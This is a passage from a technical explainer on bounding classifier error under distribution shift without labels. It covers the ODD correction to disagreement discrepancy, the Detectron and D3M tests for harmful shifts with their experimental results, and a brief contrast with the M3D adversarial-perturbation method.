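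Mishra and Liu call their correction overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD). They split the discrepancy into a part inside the overlap and a part outside it, and assume that the classifier's errors inside the overlap make up no larger a share of the shifted data than of the source data. The inside part of $\Delta(h,y^*)$ is then at most zero and can be dropped, so the critic has to match the true labelling only outside the overlap. Group A violates this assumption slightly, since its errors make up 2.0% of the shifted data and 1.6% of the source data, but dropping the inside part would make the bound only 0.4 points too low.

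The overlap is hard to find directly in high-dimensional data, so Mishra and Liu train a second network to distinguish source from shifted inputs. They multiply the critic's disagreement loss on each shifted input by this network's probability that the input is shifted. The agreement loss on source data keeps its full weight. If the network is perfect and has trained on equal numbers of both kinds of input, the probability is $1/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of source to shifted density. A critic that could count labels directly would then gain from disagreeing only where $\rho < 1/(1+\rho)$, or below about 0.62, compared with a limit of 1 without the correction. Group A has a ratio of 0.8, so the critic would now agree there, and the discrepancy in the example would fall from 31 points to 21.

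They repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on nearly the same datasets. These are the results without domain-adversarial training:

| Critic's input | Average distance, original | Average distance, ODD | Safe bounds, original | Safe bounds, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 28.4 | 25.4 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Only scores | 15.3 | 11.9 | 98.9% | 93.4% |

For critics that used only scores, the correction reduced the average distance by 22%. But 6.6% of the corrected bounds were too low, more than the 1% or so allowed by $\delta = 0.01$. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap, so that the critic agrees with the classifier too often. Where only the corrected bound failed, it was 2.5 points too low on average, so these failures were mostly small. Part of the improvement is real, because the average distance still fell from 16.1 to 12.3 points in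 the cases where neither bound was too low.

Another experiment used a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. The shifted data were comments tagged as mentioning Black people, and the source data were the rest. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 65%. The original method guaranteed an accuracy of about 58%, and the corrected one about 63%.

### A test for harmful shifts

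With few new inputs, the sampling term makes any error bound useless. At $\delta = 0.01$, the term is at least 48 percentage points for 10 inputs and 21 for 50. A developer may still want to know whether something has gone wrong, and detecting this takes less data than estimating the error rate. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test for this called Detectron.

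Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if two or more classifiers that do well on the source data are more likely to disagree on the shifted data than on the source data. This definition needs no labels, but it concerns how well the training data determine the predictions, not how many errors a particular classifier makes. To illustrate a harmless shift, they trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. It was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees.

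To test a sample of new inputs, Detectron trains a critic that starts as a copy of the deployed classifier. The critic learns to predict the true labels of the training data and to disagree with the classifier on the new inputs. Its training stops early if accuracy on separate source data falls by more than five points. Detectron then sets aside the inputs on which the critic disagrees and trains another critic on the rest, using up to five critics in total. The result is the share of inputs on which at least one critic disagreed.

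This share means little by itself, because a large network can learn to disagree on almost any small sample if it trains for long enough. Detectron therefore runs the same procedure 100 times on samples of the same size from unused source data. It raises an alarm if the share for the new inputs is above the 95th percentile of these runs. For example, if the critics disagreed on seven or fewer of 20 inputs in 95 of the source runs, Detectron raises an alarm when they disagree on 12 of 20 new inputs. When there is no shift, it should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

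Detectron trains the critics on the same inputs it uses to count disagreements. That would bias an estimate of the discrepancy, but here the source runs have the same bias. Splitting a new sample of 10 inputs and counting disagreements only on the second half would leave five inputs for the count. But if training continues until the critics disagree on every input in both the new and source samples, the test can't distinguish the two.

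A second version of Detectron averages the probabilities from the classifier and all the critics, then compares the entropy of these averages between the new inputs and the source inputs.

### How many inputs Detectron needs

Ginsberg and colleagues tried the test on three shifts:

- CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the style of CIFAR-10, lowered their classifier's accuracy from 87% to 77%.
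- Lymph node slides from a different hospital (Camelyon17) lowered accuracy from 93% to 81%.
- Records of heart-disease patients from different countries lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.70.

They compared Detectron with seven other tests, including ordinary ensembles and a classifier trained to distinguish the new inputs from source inputs. The table shows how often each method detected the shift when its false alarm rate was 5%. The last column shows the best result among the seven other tests for each sample size.

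| Shift | New inputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

Detectron's lead over the other tests is largest with 10 slides from the new hospital. With 10 photographs from CIFAR-10.1, the differences between methods are within the margin of error, and every method misses most of the shifts. With 50 patients, the disagreement version does worse than the best other test. The entropy version is more reliable, although the disagreement version is easier to interpret.

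They also adapted Projection Norm, an existing error estimator, to detect distribution shift. It detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift 39% of the time with 50 images and needed about 500 to reach 99%.

Detectron was meant to distinguish shifts that reduce accuracy from shifts that don't. These experiments don't show how often it raises an alarm for a harmless shift, because all three shifts reduced performance and the source runs contained no shift. Detectron can also miss harmful shifts when the models are too simple. If the true boundary between two classes is a curve and every critic is limited to a straight line, the critics may all agree on new inputs that they all misclassify.

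Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, object that neither Detectron nor Rosenfeld and Garg's method has a guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts. Both methods also need the training data after deployment, when privacy rules may forbid a hospital from keeping it. Their alternative, D3M, gives the network a probabilistic last layer instead of training critics. It draws many sets of predictions from this layer and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual predictions. Like Detectron, it raises an alarm only if this rate is well above the rates on source data.

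D3M can run on a small device because it only has to compute predictions. But the sampled predictions differ only through the last layer, and Nguyen and colleagues found that most of them matched the network's usual predictions. To get more disagreement, they draw each label at random according to its probability instead of taking the most likely one. D3M may therefore partly measure the network's uncertainty, and it could miss inputs that the network labels wrongly with high confidence.

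### A fixed classifier or a free pair

To estimate a classifier's error, a developer trains only the critic. In M3D, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker trains both classifiers to disagree because the target model is unknown.

The two uses also differ in whether the inputs change during training. The hospital's slides stay the same while the critic trains, so more training can only help it find a larger discrepancy, as long as it doesn't overfit. M3D's generator keeps changing the perturbed images to make its two classifiers agree, so low disagreement after training is as hard to interpret as a low discrepancy after domain-adversarial training.

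Perturbed inputs also undermine the argument that nobody is trying to make the classifier fail, as Marchant and colleagues' attack on the bound showed. A developer who perturbs labelled images doesn't need the bound, because they know the correct labels and can count the errors. The bound would be useful for unlabelled inputs that someone else may have perturbed, but its assumption is hardest to justify for those inputs.

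A weak search also has different consequences. A critic that misses much of the discrepancy could lead a hospital to adopt a detector that it should have rejected. M3D doesn't use the amount of disagreement as an estimate. A pair of classifiers that falls well short of the maximum disagreement can still help the generator learn which perturbations depend on one classifier, and the attacker can measure the result directly by trying the finished perturbations on other models.
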